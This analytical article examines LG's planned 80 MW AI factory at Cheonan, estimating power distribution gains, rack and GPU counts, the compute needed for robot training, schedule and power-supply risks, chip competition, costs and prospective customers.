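Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Many of today's AI racks distribute electricity at about 54 volts. At that voltage, a 200 kW rack needs 3,700 amperes and thick copper bars. At 800 volts it needs 250 amperes. Heat rises with the square of the current, as it does in a robot's motors, so the same copper would lose less than 1/200 as much power as heat at 800 volts.

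Using direct current also reduces the number of power conversions. The grid delivers alternating current, while chips and batteries use direct current, and a conventional data centre converts the power several times. If each conversion loses 2%, 92% of the power remains after four conversions and 96% after two. For computers that draw 67 MW, using two conversions instead of four would save almost 3 MW.

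LG may not use 800-volt direct current at Cheonan. In June, Huang wrote that LG Energy Solution planned to work with Nvidia on 800-volt systems, but LG left them out of its August announcement. The battery system that Nvidia approved in September, the "JF2 AC Link", appears from its name to connect to alternating current. LG's experience with direct current in data centres also seems limited. In April 2025, LG Electronics agreed with the Korean power company KEPCO and the builder Hanwha to supply direct current to 1 MW of a 10 MW data centre.

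### Factory-built modules

LG plans to build servers, cooling and power equipment into modules off site, then assemble the modules on site. 박 reports that LG expects this to cut construction time by more than 20%.

LG would save time by building and testing the modules while the building is under construction. Suppose that in a conventional project the building takes 12 months, and installing and testing the equipment takes another 12. If LG then needed only seven months to connect the finished modules, the total would fall from 24 months to 19, or by 21%.

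Nam reports that prefabrication can cut setup time by nearly half, which is consistent with LG's figure if "setup" means only the second stage. Prefabricated modules don't speed up grid connections or permits. LG Uplus is already using modular construction at Paju, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus Unveils Next-Generation AIDC Strategy*, so LG will have some experience with it before the Cheonan project.

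### How many racks 80 megawatts could run

LG has not said whether the 80 MW at Cheonan covers the whole site or only the computers. When LG (2022) announced that LG CNS would build a data centre in Jukjeon, it gave the size as 100 MW of power drawn from the grid, including power for cooling. If LG is counting the same way now, the computers at Cheonan will get less than 80 MW.

This estimate assumes that cooling and other equipment add 20% to the computers' power use. That leaves 80 MW ÷ 1.2 = 66.7 MW for the computers, enough for 333 racks of 200 kW each.

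| Basis of the estimate | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW for the whole site | 333 | 24,000 |
| 80 MW for the computers alone | 400 | 28,800 |
| Nvidia's ratio for Naver | 555 | 40,000 |

The last row comes from Nvidia's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*, which gives roughly 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for a 200 MW site that the Korean internet company Naver is planning. That is 144 kW per rack, well below Edaily's 200 kW. Edaily's figure may be the peak power that a building must be able to supply, while Nvidia's may be typical use. LG has to build for the peak, so 333 racks is the safer estimate.

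### How much of the site robots could use

Nvidia reported in its GR00T N1 paper that pretraining took about 50,000 GPU-hours on H100s, an older generation of chip. If the 24,000 GPUs at Cheonan were no faster, they could do the same work in about two hours. A model that needed 100 times as much computing would take about nine days. Researchers train many versions before they settle on one, so the real demand would be higher, but one robot model would not use the full capacity of a site this size all year.

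장 (2026) reports in *SI 넘어선 LG CNS, LG전자 로봇 두뇌 키운다…'원 LG' 핵심축 부상* that LG Electronics is paying LG CNS 189.7 billion won for GPUs, storage and other infrastructure to train its robots. The three-year contract starts in August 2026 and is for the data factory in Yangjae, which is separate from the AI factories. Edaily cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million, or 11.8 billion won, for a Vera Rubin rack. At that price, the whole contract would buy 16 racks, about 5% of what Cheonan could hold.

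Producing synthetic data could take much more computing time. LG wants to add about 400,000 hours of training data in 2027. Generating all of that as video at the speed Nvidia reported for GR00T N1, 120 GPU-hours per hour of video, would take 48 million GPU-hours. That would occupy the whole Cheonan data centre for 83 days, though newer chips and video models should be much faster.

Robot models will also have grown by the time Cheonan opens. If LG needs ten times as much computing by 2028, it would need 160 racks instead of 16, almost half the site. That is possible, given that Nvidia used 19 times as much human video for GR00T 2 as for GR00T N1.7. At today's scale, though, LG would have most of the site left for its cars, its language models and paying customers. The robots will add little to the load because they run their models on board.

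LG's robot programme doesn't have to wait for Cheonan either. It will have the computers at Yangjae, and Nam reports that LG also plans to use Microsoft's cloud to train AI models for manufacturing and logistics. A delay at Cheonan would therefore hurt LG's data-centre business more than it would hurt CLOiD.

### What could delay Cheonan

Cheonan's schedule looks tight compared with Paju's. LG announced in May 2024 that it would buy the Paju site (Oladimeji, 2026, *LG to Invest Additional $910m in 200MW Data Center Near Seoul*), and the first building is due three years later. For Cheonan, LG has at most 22 months from the August announcement. If factory-built modules cut Paju's 36 months by 20%, Cheonan would still take 29 months and open around January 2029. LG can meet its date only if it had already done a lot of the preparation by August or works much faster than at Paju.

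LG has less control over the electricity supply than over any other part of the plan. Paju will draw its power from a substation next to the site. LG Uplus also signed an agreement in June to secure emergency generators for Paju and other sites, according to Han (2026), in *LG Uplus and GnCenergy Co., Ltd. Join Forces to Build Power Infrastructure*. LG has not disclosed whether Cheonan has a comparable connection, whether KEPCO has agreed to supply 80 MW, or whether the site has its permits. A power contract for Cheonan would be better evidence of progress than another memorandum.

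LG also has to compete with other Korean companies for chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that Naver's site would grow from 55 to 200 MW by 2028, with investment from Nvidia and the asset manager Brookfield. SK Group is building an AI factory with more than 50,000 GPUs and plans to finish the first phase by late 2027, according to NVIDIA (2025). LG's order of 24,000 GPUs would be smaller than either, and Nvidia has announced an investment in Naver's project but not in LG's. If chips run short, Nvidia may supply other companies before LG.

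The chips will probably cost far more than the building. At Morgan Stanley's price, 333 racks come to $2.6 billion. Reports differ on whether LG is investing 1.3 trillion won in total in the 200 MW site at Paju or adding that amount to an earlier 616 billion. Scaled down to 80 MW, the Paju investment would be between $360 million and $540 million, presumably without the servers, which customers at such sites usually bring. LG has not said who will pay for the servers at Cheonan.

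LG could spread the cost by opening the building with a few racks and adding more as customers sign up. In that case, it could announce an 80 MW AI factory in 2028 while most of the floor is still empty. The power the installed computers use would be a better measure of progress than the site's capacity.

### Finding customers

In late October, LG Electronics' finance chief said the company's orders for AI cooling had passed 3 trillion won, roughly $2 billion. LG is also building its first American chiller factory, in Virginia. 박 reports that it should open in the first half of 2027. The cooling business doesn't depend on Cheonan, because LG's chillers can be used in data centres that other companies design.

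Complete data centres are harder to sell. Koo met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on 21 September, and LG and Microsoft agreed to start with cooling equipment and expand to prefabricated data centres later. According to Edaily (2026), LG CNS wants to start selling its AI infrastructure and robot platform outside the group in 2027. That is about a year before Cheonan is due, so the first customers would have to judge the design by the smaller reference site, if LG finishes that on time.
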